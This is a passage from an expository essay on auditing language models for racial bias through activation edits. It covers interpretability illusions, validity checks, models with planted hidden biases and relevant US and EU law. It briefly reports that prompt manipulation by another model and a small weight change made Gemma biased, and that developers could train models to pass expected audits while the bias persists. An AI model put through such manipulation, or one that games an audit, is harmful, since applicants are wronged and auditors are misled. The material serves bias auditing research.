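output = 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃

Only the third unit normally carries the input to the output. The first unit varies with x but has no effect on the output, and the second could affect the output but is always zero. Makelov and colleagues then swap along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2, which combines these two units. If the target input is 1 and the source input is 5, the edited activation is (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This matches the source's output, even though the edit leaves the third unit unchanged. The swap works by transferring the difference between the inputs from the first unit to the second,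 which can affect the output.

They found a similar effect in GPT-2 Small. Given a sentence in which Mary and John go to a store and John hands something to someone, the model should continue with "Mary". The researchers searched for a single direction that would make it prefer "John". Here are the reductions they measured in the model's preference for the correct name, where more than 100 percent means that the preference reversed on average:

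| Where they patched | Whole activation | Direction found by the search | Same direction without the part that later steps ignore |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP in layer 8 | −8% | 46.7% | 13.5% |
| Residual stream after layer 8 | 123.6% | 140.7% | 127.5% |

In the MLP, patching one direction had a large effect, but patching the whole activation, including that direction, slightly strengthened the correct answer. Removing the part of the direction that doesn't affect later steps also eliminated most of its effect. Neither of these warning signs appeared in the residual stream.

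The first warning sign, a subspace that works better than the whole activation, is harder to interpret in an audit. Nguyen and Tan's race subspace fit this pattern, but the whole activation also encoded the applicants' grades. The comparison is informative only when the two applicants' files differ in group membership and nothing else.

In their reply, Wu and colleagues reject the word "illusion" and regard these pathways as facts about how networks represent information. They also apply the test in the table's last column to the three-unit network. Keeping only the part of the third unit's direction that affects the output reduces the edited answer from 5 to 1.8, so the test would reject this direction even though it is plainly the correct one.

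This counterexample depends on Wu and colleagues leaving the remaining part of the direction shorter than length one. If we scale it back to length one, as a swap along a direction normally requires, the edited answer is 5 again. But the misleading direction then gives 5 as well, so the test cannot tell the two apart in this network with either scaling. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the distinction is artificial in their example, because rotating the axes makes the two directions exchange roles. Their evidence from GPT-2 is stronger because other researchers had already identified which parts of the model do this task and found no significant contribution from that MLP.

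Wu and colleagues also object that the MLP direction changed the model's answer in at most 4.2 percent of cases, which they consider a failed search. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that shifting a preference by almost half matters even if the answer stays the same, since several components may contribute to it. Makelov and colleagues' view seems more appropriate for fairness audits. Cyberey and colleagues report shifts of a few percentage points in a probability, and a dormant pathway could easily produce a shift of that size without reversing many decisions.

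### Activations that no file produces

Both sides of this dispute would agree that an edit should put the model into a state it could reach by reading a text. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) compared edited activations with natural ones for three common methods: adding a difference in means, rebuilding activations with a sparse autoencoder, and swapping a learned subspace. All three methods produced activations that differed measurably from natural ones.

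Even a small edit can do this. Grant and colleagues construct a network that reads four numbers and sorts inputs into classes A and B. The examples of A are (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), and the examples of B are (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). Three units then compute

0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5

h₂ − 0.5

h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄

and any negative result becomes zero. The network answers "A" if the sum of the three is above zero. The two A examples score 0.25 and 0.5, and both B examples score 0. The third unit is zero for all four.

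The difference in means from B to A is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding it to the first B example gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), which scores 0.5. That entire score comes from the third unit, which is never active for a real member of A, even though the edit appears to have worked. The researchers added the difference only once, so even an edit the same size as the real gap between groups can activate a pathway that real inputs do not.

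This happens because a group's average may not resemble any of its members. The mean of the two A examples is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), which scores 0, so the network would not classify it as A. Similarly, the average activation for white applicants might not correspond to any white applicant.

An edit's effects can depend on the rest of the prompt. Grant and colleagues extend their example to three classes and a context value. The edited input still gets the answer "A" in some contexts, but in others it gets "C", which those contexts never produce without the edit. An auditor who checked an edit on loan files could therefore miss an effect that appears only when the file mentions, say, a bankruptcy.

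Grant and colleagues don't consider every departure from natural activations harmful, since the decision is unaffected if later layers ignore the changed part. To reduce the departures, they add a penalty during the search for a subspace that compares each edited activation with the average of natural activations with the intended values. For a race swap, these natural activations would come from applicants of the other race with the same finances. In an artificial task, training on the penalty alone reduced the distance between edited and natural activations from 0.032 to 0.007 and kept accuracy above 99 percent. The resulting edits also worked better on classes outside the training set. In a language model with seven billion parameters, a small penalty reduced the distance without lowering accuracy. They concede that a smaller distance does not guarantee that no hidden pathway remains,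 and that they have no general way to identify harmful departures.

Researchers can also go wrong by making the search too flexible. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter and colleagues prove that, under fairly weak assumptions, a sufficiently flexible map can match any algorithm to any network that solves the same task. In experiments, they also found a map under which two small language models seemed to follow an algorithm for the Mary and John task, even though neither model could do the task. A map this flexible could find a "race variable" in a lending model that has none.

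Restricting the search to straight directions and flat subspaces prevents this result, but it may miss information that the model stores in another form. Canby and colleagues found that curved edits were more reliable than straight ones in BERT's early and middle layers, so the restriction has a real drawback. Success on new data also provides some protection, because the proof by Sutter and colleagues guarantees only that a perfect map exists, not that a map learned from a limited number of examples would work on others.

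### Caution as part of the effect

An edit that changes only race can still give a confusing result, because recognising race may make a model more careful. *Aligned but Blind* tested this by asking a Llama 3 model to pair the words "black" and "white" with pleasant or unpleasant words, phrases about guilt or innocence, and weapons or harmless objects. In these prompts, the version with further training tended to treat "black" as a colour. Sun and colleagues suspected this kept it from applying the caution it had learned about race.

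Patching the activations of "black" and "white" from the phrase "Race: black and white" into the pairing prompts reduced biased pairings from 97.3 to 71.2 percent. The share that linked "black" with weapons fell from 90 to 57.5 percent, and the share that linked it with guilt from 100 to 82.5 percent. Patching early layers worked best. Because adding information about race reduced bias, removing it might make such a model more biased.

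In an audit, the measured effect of an edit can combine a stereotype with a reaction against it. Suppose recognising an applicant as Black lowers a credit score by 0.6 through a stereotype and raises it by 0.5 through trained caution. A complete race swap would measure a net effect of 0.1. This correctly measures how differently the model would treat the same applicant if she were white, but an auditor would be wrong to infer that the model has no stereotype. If neutralising race removed the caution but left some of the stereotype, the edited model could be less fair than the original.

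The experiment does not show that this happens in lending. Nobody would read "Lakisha" as a colour, and the measured bias was much smaller with names. The patch also made race more salient for both words, while a swap changes which race the model represents. An edit that makes race more or less prominent without changing which race is represented would help separate the two effects.

### Turning an edit back into text

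Since the trouble with an edit is that nobody can see what it changed, one remedy is to translate it into words. Avitan, Cotterell and colleagues (2024), in *Intervention Lens*, did this with short online biographies. A text encoder turned each biography into a list of numbers, the researchers edited the gender in that list, and a second model wrote a text to match the result:

new text = decode(edit(encode(original text)))

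The edits usually changed gender. Annotators read 82 percent of the women's biographies as male after a swap, compared with 3 percent before. But the edits also changed other details. When the researchers changed men to women, doctors' titles often changed from "Dr." to "Ms". Changing women to men made "developer" and "managers" more common and "classrooms" less common. In one example, a Florida lawyer named Barry Wax became a woman, and with a stronger edit her practice consisted of family law.

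After the researchers removed gender from women's biographies, annotators read 66 percent of them as male and 26 percent as female. As with the missing country in Arif and colleagues' study, removing an applicant's group membership may in practice place them in the model's default group.

The method can itself introduce changes, because the decoder paraphrases and sometimes alters numbers or places even without an edit. Avitan and colleagues account for this by comparing their word counts with those from texts decoded without an edit, but they acknowledge that they cannot fully separate the two sources of change. They also used an encoder that summarises a whole text in a single list of numbers, and texts of at most 64 tokens. A language model spreads a loan file over thousands of activations, so decoding an edit to one of them is harder. For now, the method is better at revealing an unwanted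 association than at certifying that an edit has none.

### Separating recognition from use

Another remedy is to find the sparse features that cause biased answers and leave alone those that only recognise the group. In *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, Shan and Mueller tested this on Gemma-2-9B with tasks that linked names, professions and levels of education to demographic groups. They used one method to select features that were active when a group was present and another to select features that contributed to the model's answer.

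Removing the features that contributed to the answer reduced racial and gender stereotypes about professions, and the model could still identify which group a name suggested. For education, this method increased overall bias, and the first method worked better. An auditor therefore cannot choose one method in advance for every kind of bias. The researchers tested only one family of models, on English tasks about occupations, and they note that removing features can make a model's text less fluent.

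This result is more useful for repairing a model than for auditing one, because removing an association does not move the applicant to another group. The result also makes it more plausible that swapping the model's internal representation of race could change the race it reports without changing its decisions.

### Subtracting prestige from race

In the two-axis model, the obvious solution is to measure a prestige direction too and subtract it from the race direction. Ma (2026), in *Computational Basis of Large Language Models' Decision Making in Social Simulation*, gives the formula for two directions v₁ and v₂:

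v₁ without v₂ = v₁ − (v₁·v₂ / ‖v₂‖²) v₂

If the auditor measures prestige as (0, 1), subtracting it from (2, 0.6) leaves (2, 0). The false effect of 0.6 disappears.

The result is only as good as the measured prestige direction, however. Suppose that the auditor's examples of prestigious backgrounds are more often white, so that she measures prestige as (0.5, 1). The product v₁·v₂ is 1.6, the squared length of v₂ is 1.25, and the formula gives

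(2, 0.6) − 1.28 × (0.5, 1) = (1.36, −0.68)

The corrected direction is at a right angle to the measured prestige direction, but it still changes the prestige value that the model uses. The edit now has an effect of −0.68 instead of 0.6, so the correction has replaced a false bias in one direction with a slightly larger one in the other. Ma reduces this risk by randomising all other variables while varying one, which balances the examples but cannot undo an association that the model itself makes.

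Ma tested the approach on Llama-3.1-8B in a dictator game, in which the model decides how much money to give another player. The prompts varied the model's assigned gender and age, the wording of the game, and whether the players would meet afterwards. Ma isolated the gender direction and edited the model at 31 layers with 61 strengths, a total of 1,891 combinations. In 320 of them, a female persona had a statistically significant effect on giving, and in 284 of those, no other variable was significantly affected.

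The details of this result suggest that the edits did not give precise control, although it at first appears to show that they did. The strength of the edit had almost no correlation with the size of the gender effect. Of the 320 significant effects, 315 were positive, including many from edits that should have reduced the effect. Before any edit, the female persona had a positive coefficient of 0.21, too uncertain to be significant. If that were its true size and the edits did nothing, about 20 percent of repetitions of the experiment would still reach significance, nearly all with a positive sign, compared with the 17 percent observed.

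Ma also limited the edit to the part of the isolated gender direction that pointed along the difference between giving $10 and giving nothing. This part is a multiple of the same decision direction whatever variable one starts from, so injecting it pushes the model to give more or less and does not change its gender. The formula is a sensible way to reduce entanglement, but this experiment does not show that it works.

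### When class is part of the question

So far, the 0.6 in the two-axis model has counted as an error, but whether it is one depends on why prestige differs between the groups. If the auditor's texts happened to give white people better jobs, the difference is an accident of her examples. The model may also rate an applicant's background as less prestigious because it has identified her as Black. She then loses 0.6 because of her race, even though the score depends only on prestige. Subtracting prestige from the race direction and holding it fixed would hide this stereotyping.

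An auditor can partly distinguish these cases by editing race alone at an early layer and measuring prestige at a later one. If prestige falls, the model is inferring it from race, and the resulting change in the score is part of the effect of race. If prestige stays the same, the difference probably came from the example texts or something else about the names.

The remaining question is whether an edit to race should also change class, and measurement can't settle it. This is another form of Kohler-Hausmann's objection. If class is part of what race means socially, holding class constant changes the question. In the two-axis model, the answer is 0 if prestige stays fixed and 0.6 if it changes along with race, so the auditor has to specify which of these counterfactual applicants she means.

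## What an edit-based audit needs before it counts as evidence

Suppose an auditor edits the race representation in a bank's model and finds that denials rise by 5 percentage points. The edit is her measuring instrument, so she must show that it measures the effect of race before the 5-point rise counts as evidence. Psychologists face the same problem with questionnaires, and their standards apply here too. A measure should agree with other measures of the same thing (convergent validity), should not respond to things it isn't meant to measure (discriminant validity), and should predict what happens outside the test (predictive validity).

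### Agreement, separation and prediction

Agreement between methods is the easiest of these to show and the easiest to overrate. In credit scoring, Cyberey and colleagues found that two gender vectors and a set of first names all gave results in the same direction. But two methods can agree because they share a confound. A subspace trained to reproduce the effect of changing a name will agree with changing the name, even if the name affects the model's output by signaling class. Agreement is stronger evidence when the methods would go wrong in different ways, as with a direction learned from sentences that state race and a text swap that changes only a college.

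Separating one property from another is harder. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, generated sentences labelled for voice, tense, sentiment and subject matter, and looked for the corresponding features in two small language models. Steering the best feature for one property often changed other properties too, even though most features responded to only one of the four, which would normally count as success.

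The features also hardly interacted, which can mislead an auditor because features that don't interact can still each affect more than one property. Suppose steering one feature raises positive sentiment by 10 points and past tense by 4, while steering another raises past tense by 8 and positive sentiment by 3. If steering both raises positive sentiment by exactly 13 and past tense by exactly 12, the effects add up, even though each feature changes both properties. An auditor who shows that race and class have separate features, or that a classifier can tell them apart, still has to measure what the race edit does to class.

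The auditor can use the edit to predict the result of a text swap that nobody has run, and she should write the prediction down before running the swap. If an edit at the natural dose (a dose of 1) raises denials by 2 percentage points, changing the names in 1,000 new files should produce about 20 more denials, provided that the name acts mainly through the group representation. The mortgage reversals in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* don't allow such a prediction, because they came from an edit 40 times as large as the shift a name causes, and no name swap can cause a shift that large.

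Those reversals could instead predict how easily someone could corrupt the model. Tripathy and Buckmann report that a second language model made Gemma significantly biased against applicants with Black names by repeatedly adjusting the prompt. They also trained a consistent bias into Gemma by changing fewer than 6,000 parameters in one layer. These results concern security, and the auditor should report them separately from any claim about how the model treats applicants now.

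### A protocol

An auditor could turn these requirements into the following steps:

1. Fix the main comparison and the threshold before running any edits. An audit offers many choices of layer, direction, dose and outcome, and some combination will usually show a gap. Vohra and Ravikiran fixed their primary test before collecting data and reported later additions separately.
2. Start at the natural dose, measured in the files under audit. Larger doses can follow, but they answer a different question.
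3. Run placebo edits of the same size. Random directions show what any push of that size does. Swaps between two applicants of the same race show what changing the person does when race stays the same.
4. Check for off-target effects. The edited model should report a different race but the same income, age and class, and the decision should still respond to the applicant's finances as before.
5. Learn the direction from several kinds of cue, such as stated race, names and dialect, and test each direction on the others. A direction that works only on names may represent something about names.
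6. Repeat the test in every format the deployed system uses. Vohra and Ravikiran warn that a model cleared in one format has no certificate for the others.
7. Plant a gap of known size in the results and check that the analysis recovers it. Otherwise, a finding of no effect may only mean that the audit was too weak.

The threshold, which is the largest effect that counts as negligible, needs the most thought, and Cyberey and colleagues do not say how large it should be. Suppose the auditor sets it at 2 percentage points. She should then compare the whole confidence interval with the threshold, because an estimate can differ reliably from zero and still be negligible, or be close to zero and still leave a large effect possible:

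| Estimated effect on denials | 95% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 0.4 to 1.6 | Real but negligible, so the model passes |
| 1 point | −2 to 4 | Inconclusive |
| 5 points | 3.5 to 6.5 | The model fails |

Vohra and Ravikiran took the thresholds for their later tests from Lukk's published effects. That is a sensible way to test whether an earlier finding holds up, but it does not establish how large a gap is acceptable. The acceptable size also depends on the decision. For *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents*, Alexander, Li and colleagues (2026) showed 500 American adults pairs of cases in which a model behaved differently for different groups, and asked which case deserved review first. Participants prioritized cases with high stakes or broad relevance and were influenced less by the size of the gap. Of 306 cases, a job interview ranked first and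 bedtime reading last.

An audit also needs enough placebos. If the race edit were no different from a random edit, it would have a 1 in 20 chance of producing a larger effect than all 19 placebos. A larger effect than all 19 therefore gives a p-value of 0.05, which is enough for a single planned comparison. With 36 comparisons and the correction that Vohra and Ravikiran used, a lone positive result would need a p-value of about 0.0014, which requires at least 719 placebos. Fixing one main comparison in advance reduces that minimum to 19.

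### Testing the audit on models with a known bias

An audit could pass all these checks and still report an effect of class as an effect of race if the model's representations of the two overlap. The most direct test is to train models whose biases the auditor already knows. One model would learn to reject Black applicants whatever their class, another to reject working-class applicants whatever their race, and a third to use only finances. The training files would state race and class separately and vary them independently. The auditor would then run the same race edit on all three models. If the edit isolates race, it should have a large effect only on the first.

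No published study appears to have run this test, but several have built parts of it. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B to show one of three biases on medical questions: choosing a diagnosis of rheumatoid arthritis for women, aggressive treatment for young patients, or low doses for Asian patients. For each bias, they wrote 1,500 training questions that mentioned the group and 500 that did not, so that the model would learn to react to the group instead of always choosing the same answer. An AI agent then questioned 163 such models, with and without tools for examining activations, and tried to describe the hidden bias.

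The agent found the racial bias most often and the age bias least often. Tools that used the model's internals helped it find the racial bias, but steering the model towards honesty made the agent worse at finding the age bias. The study is therefore good evidence that planting biases can test how well an audit works. But the agent was searching for an unknown bias, whereas an internal swap measures the size of a suspected one. The researchers also did not swap patients' identities inside the model or contrast race with class.

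A related benchmark includes both race and class. In *LIBERTy*, Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) wrote equations that determine an invented job applicant's race, gender, age, socioeconomic status, education, experience and overall quality, and had GPT-4o turn the values into a personal statement. To change an applicant's race, they used Judea Pearl's three-step procedure, as in the law school example, and then had GPT-4o write a new statement with the same outline and background details. Because they wrote the equations, they know how much each attribute should matter to a model that has learned the equations.

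The true effect of race was 0.64 on the researchers' scale, and three models trained on these statements came fairly close, with scores from 0.52 to 0.74. The true effect of age was 0.91, but the models scored only 0.50 to 0.61. Training a model on data with a known bias does not guarantee that it learns a bias of the same size, so an auditor would first have to measure the model's bias with text swaps.

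The benchmark also has to match the kind of effect the edit measures. In the equations for job applicants, gender affects quality only through attributes such as education and experience. If a model had learned this, a perfect internal gender swap should have no effect, because it leaves the education in the statement unchanged. Toker and colleagues would still record an effect of 0.37, because their new statement describes the education the applicant would have had if their gender were different. The right comparison for an internal swap is a statement in which only the gender changes.

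They also tested a method that removes a concept's linear traces from the activations, much like projecting out. It ordered pairs of effects correctly 46 percent of the time, about the same as guessing, compared with 75 percent for the best method on the same data. But they could test it only on statements about diseases, where removing a symptom means that the patient does not have it, whereas it isn't clear what removing someone's race would mean.

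A good test would also vary the strength of the bias. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) did this while studying reward models, which score answers during training. The researchers started with preferences between hiring recommendations and, with probability 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 or 1, reversed each one that went against gender stereotypes. An audit of models trained at these six levels should at least rank them correctly by bias.

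With such models, the auditor could measure how far each edit responds to the wrong attribute. Suppose that training produces a 20-point effect of race in one model and a 20-point effect of class in another. The race edit measures 18 points in the first and 6 in the second, while the class edit measures 4 and 18. If effects add up, then for any other model

race edit = 0.9 × effect of race + 0.3 × effect of class

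class edit = 0.2 × effect of race + 0.9 × effect of class

A 9-point change from the race edit could then come from a 10-point effect of race or a 30-point effect of class. The class edit distinguishes the two, because it would produce a 2-point change in the first case and a 27-point change in the second. This calculation assumes that the same weights hold in the bank's model, which was not trained to have a known bias.

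That assumption is the approach's weak point. *AuditBench* (2026), a collection of 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, found that results from models trained in one way often did not carry over to models trained in another. Training can also damage a model. In the medical study, Wang and colleagues found that the usual method, training directly on the biased answers, considerably reduced medical accuracy, while training on preferred and rejected answers reduced it much less. They could then move a model's weights a fifth of the way back towards the original without weakening the planted bias. An auditor should train the race-only and class-only models by several methods and trust the edit only if it separates race from class in all of them.

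### Treatment and impact in US law

US law recognises two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic such as race or sex. Disparate impact means using a rule that looks neutral but disproportionately harms a protected group, without sufficient justification or when a less harmful alternative would serve the same purpose. In the classic case, *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), a power company required a high school diploma and test scores for jobs that did not need them, which excluded many Black workers. The Supreme Court held that this violated the Civil Rights Act even without intent to discriminate.

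An internal dependence on race is relevant mainly to claims of disparate treatment. At the natural dose, an edit that isolates race addresses the question Nabi and Shpitser quoted from an appeals court, about changing only race. But disparate treatment usually requires intent, and a bank that unknowingly buys a biased model differs from a loan officer who dislikes Black applicants. A dependence that appears only at 40 times the natural dose does not by itself support a claim of disparate treatment or disparate impact, because the model has not treated any applicant differently and the approval rates are equal.

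A disparate impact claimant needs to show the gap in outcomes and the practice that causes it, but does not need to know how the model represents race. Later in the case, a rejected applicant could still use an internal edit to argue that the employer had a less harmful alternative, if neutralising the race direction closes the gap and the model still selects qualified people.

Federal enforcement of disparate impact law has weakened. In April 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to give such enforcement low priority. The order did not change the Civil Rights Act, which has expressly covered disparate impact in employment since 1991, so workers can still sue.

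### What New York and the EU ask for

New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers to have an independent auditor check certain automated hiring tools for bias. As Alexander and colleagues note, the audit has to report impact ratios:

impact ratio = selection rate of a group / selection rate of the group selected most often

In Karvonen and Marks's experiment, Mistral selected 33.9 percent of white applicants and 45.5 percent of Black applicants for interviews when the prompt described Meta. The impact ratio for white applicants is 0.75. Under the federal four-fifths rule, a ratio below 0.8 suggests a possible problem. The New York law requires employers to publish the ratios but sets no minimum.

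An impact ratio and an internal swap can give different results and both be correct. In the experiment, each résumé appeared under both kinds of name, so the ratio of 0.75 reflects only the names. A New York audit normally uses real applicants, whose qualifications may differ between groups. A tool that used only income would pass an internal race swap but could still have an impact ratio of 0.6.

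The EU's AI Act classifies software that sorts job applications and some credit-scoring systems as high-risk, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* page. *Article 10*, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires developers of such systems to examine their training and test data for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination and to take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate them, but it does not require a particular test.

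These obligations are not yet in force for hiring and credit. They were due to apply in August 2026, but an amendment published that July postponed them (Official Journal of the European Union, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, 2026). The new date is 2 December 2027, according to a timeline last updated in October 2026 (European Parliament Research, *AI Act*, 2025). The delay was partly because the technical standards were late. Developers who follow the official standards can presume that they comply with the law, but by October 2026 the standards bodies had finished only the one on quality management.

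The amendment also added *Article 4a*, which lets developers of high-risk systems exceptionally use sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, when strictly necessary to find and correct bias. Auditors need this data to audit real outcomes, because they must know each applicant's group, but not for text swaps or internal swaps, where they assign the group themselves. The amendment gives developers of other AI systems a similar permission, but artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents* show that it does not require them to test for bias.

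Neither New York's impact-ratio rule nor Article 10 of the AI Act requires evidence from activations, and there is no well-known case of a regulator accepting an activation edit as proof of discrimination. Tripathy and Buckmann, writing in a personal capacity, argue that regulators should combine tests of a model's decisions with tests of its internal representations. Internal evidence could still help a developer document its search for bias under the AI Act, but relying on a successful edit alone would be risky.

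### Who can look inside

Outsiders can currently audit a model's internals only if its weights are public or the developer gives them access. In *Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), Casper and colleagues argued that auditors should have full access to a model's weights, activations and gradients, which show how small changes inside the model affect its output. As Cyberey and colleagues summarise the argument, this access lets auditors search more widely for failures and understand their causes. They add that the paper did not provide a concrete method, which they intended their steering audit to supply. They also cite a 2025 study by Che and colleagues, which found that altering a model's weights or activations can help predict how badly it will behave under the worst prompts.

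Later evidence supports internal access less strongly than the title of the 2024 paper suggests. In *AuditBench*, tools that only prompted a model and read its answers did best overall, although tools with internal access helped on some models. The auditing agents also often failed to use relevant evidence that the tools had found. However, these agents were looking for unknown behaviours, whereas an edit-based audit tests whether a known group representation affects a decision. Prompts can test this only indirectly, because the representation is inside the model.

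Public weights do not guarantee that auditors can test the system a bank uses. The bank may train an open model further on its own loan files, add instructions and combine the model's answer with a conventional credit score. An audit of the public version would then test a different system from the one that assesses applicants. Developers of closed models can edit their own models' activations, as Anthropic did with Claude 3 Sonnet, but outsiders would have to trust the results.

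A developer could reduce the need for trust without releasing the weights. The auditor would send the developer several sets of paired texts, some contrasting Black and white people and others contrasting people of the same race, and hide which set was which. The developer would compute the directions from these sets, apply them at the agreed dose and return the decisions. Hiding which set was which would be difficult if the texts stated race outright, so the auditor would also need to inspect the code or run it in a secure facility.

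### Keeping outcomes as the legal standard

There are good reasons to keep judging discrimination by decisions. A direction in a model's activations harms a loan applicant only if it affects a decision, such as whether to approve the loan. Outcome tests also apply equally to open models, closed models and human loan officers, so a court can compare a bank's new system with the one it replaced. Internal tests have no agreed standard for which layer to edit, how strongly to edit it, or what control edit to compare it with, so two experts could edit the same model and reach opposite conclusions.

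Cyberey and colleagues object that developers may train models to pass the tests they expect without fixing the underlying problem. This is a serious weakness of fixed text swaps, and a reason for regulators to change the cues and keep some secret. But developers could also prepare for an internal audit. For example, they could train a model until the published race direction had no effect on its decisions, while another representation of race still influenced them.

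Outcome tests do not settle what is fair, because someone still has to choose the standard of comparison. *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators* (2026) compares generated pictures with US population data, but does not recommend demographic accuracy as the preferred standard. Only 5 percent of US lawyers are Black, so pictures that matched this figure could reinforce historical exclusion. A legislature can debate whether 5 percent is the right target, or whether a bank should have to justify an impact ratio of 0.75. Setting a legal limit for a change along a direction at layer 24 would be much harder.
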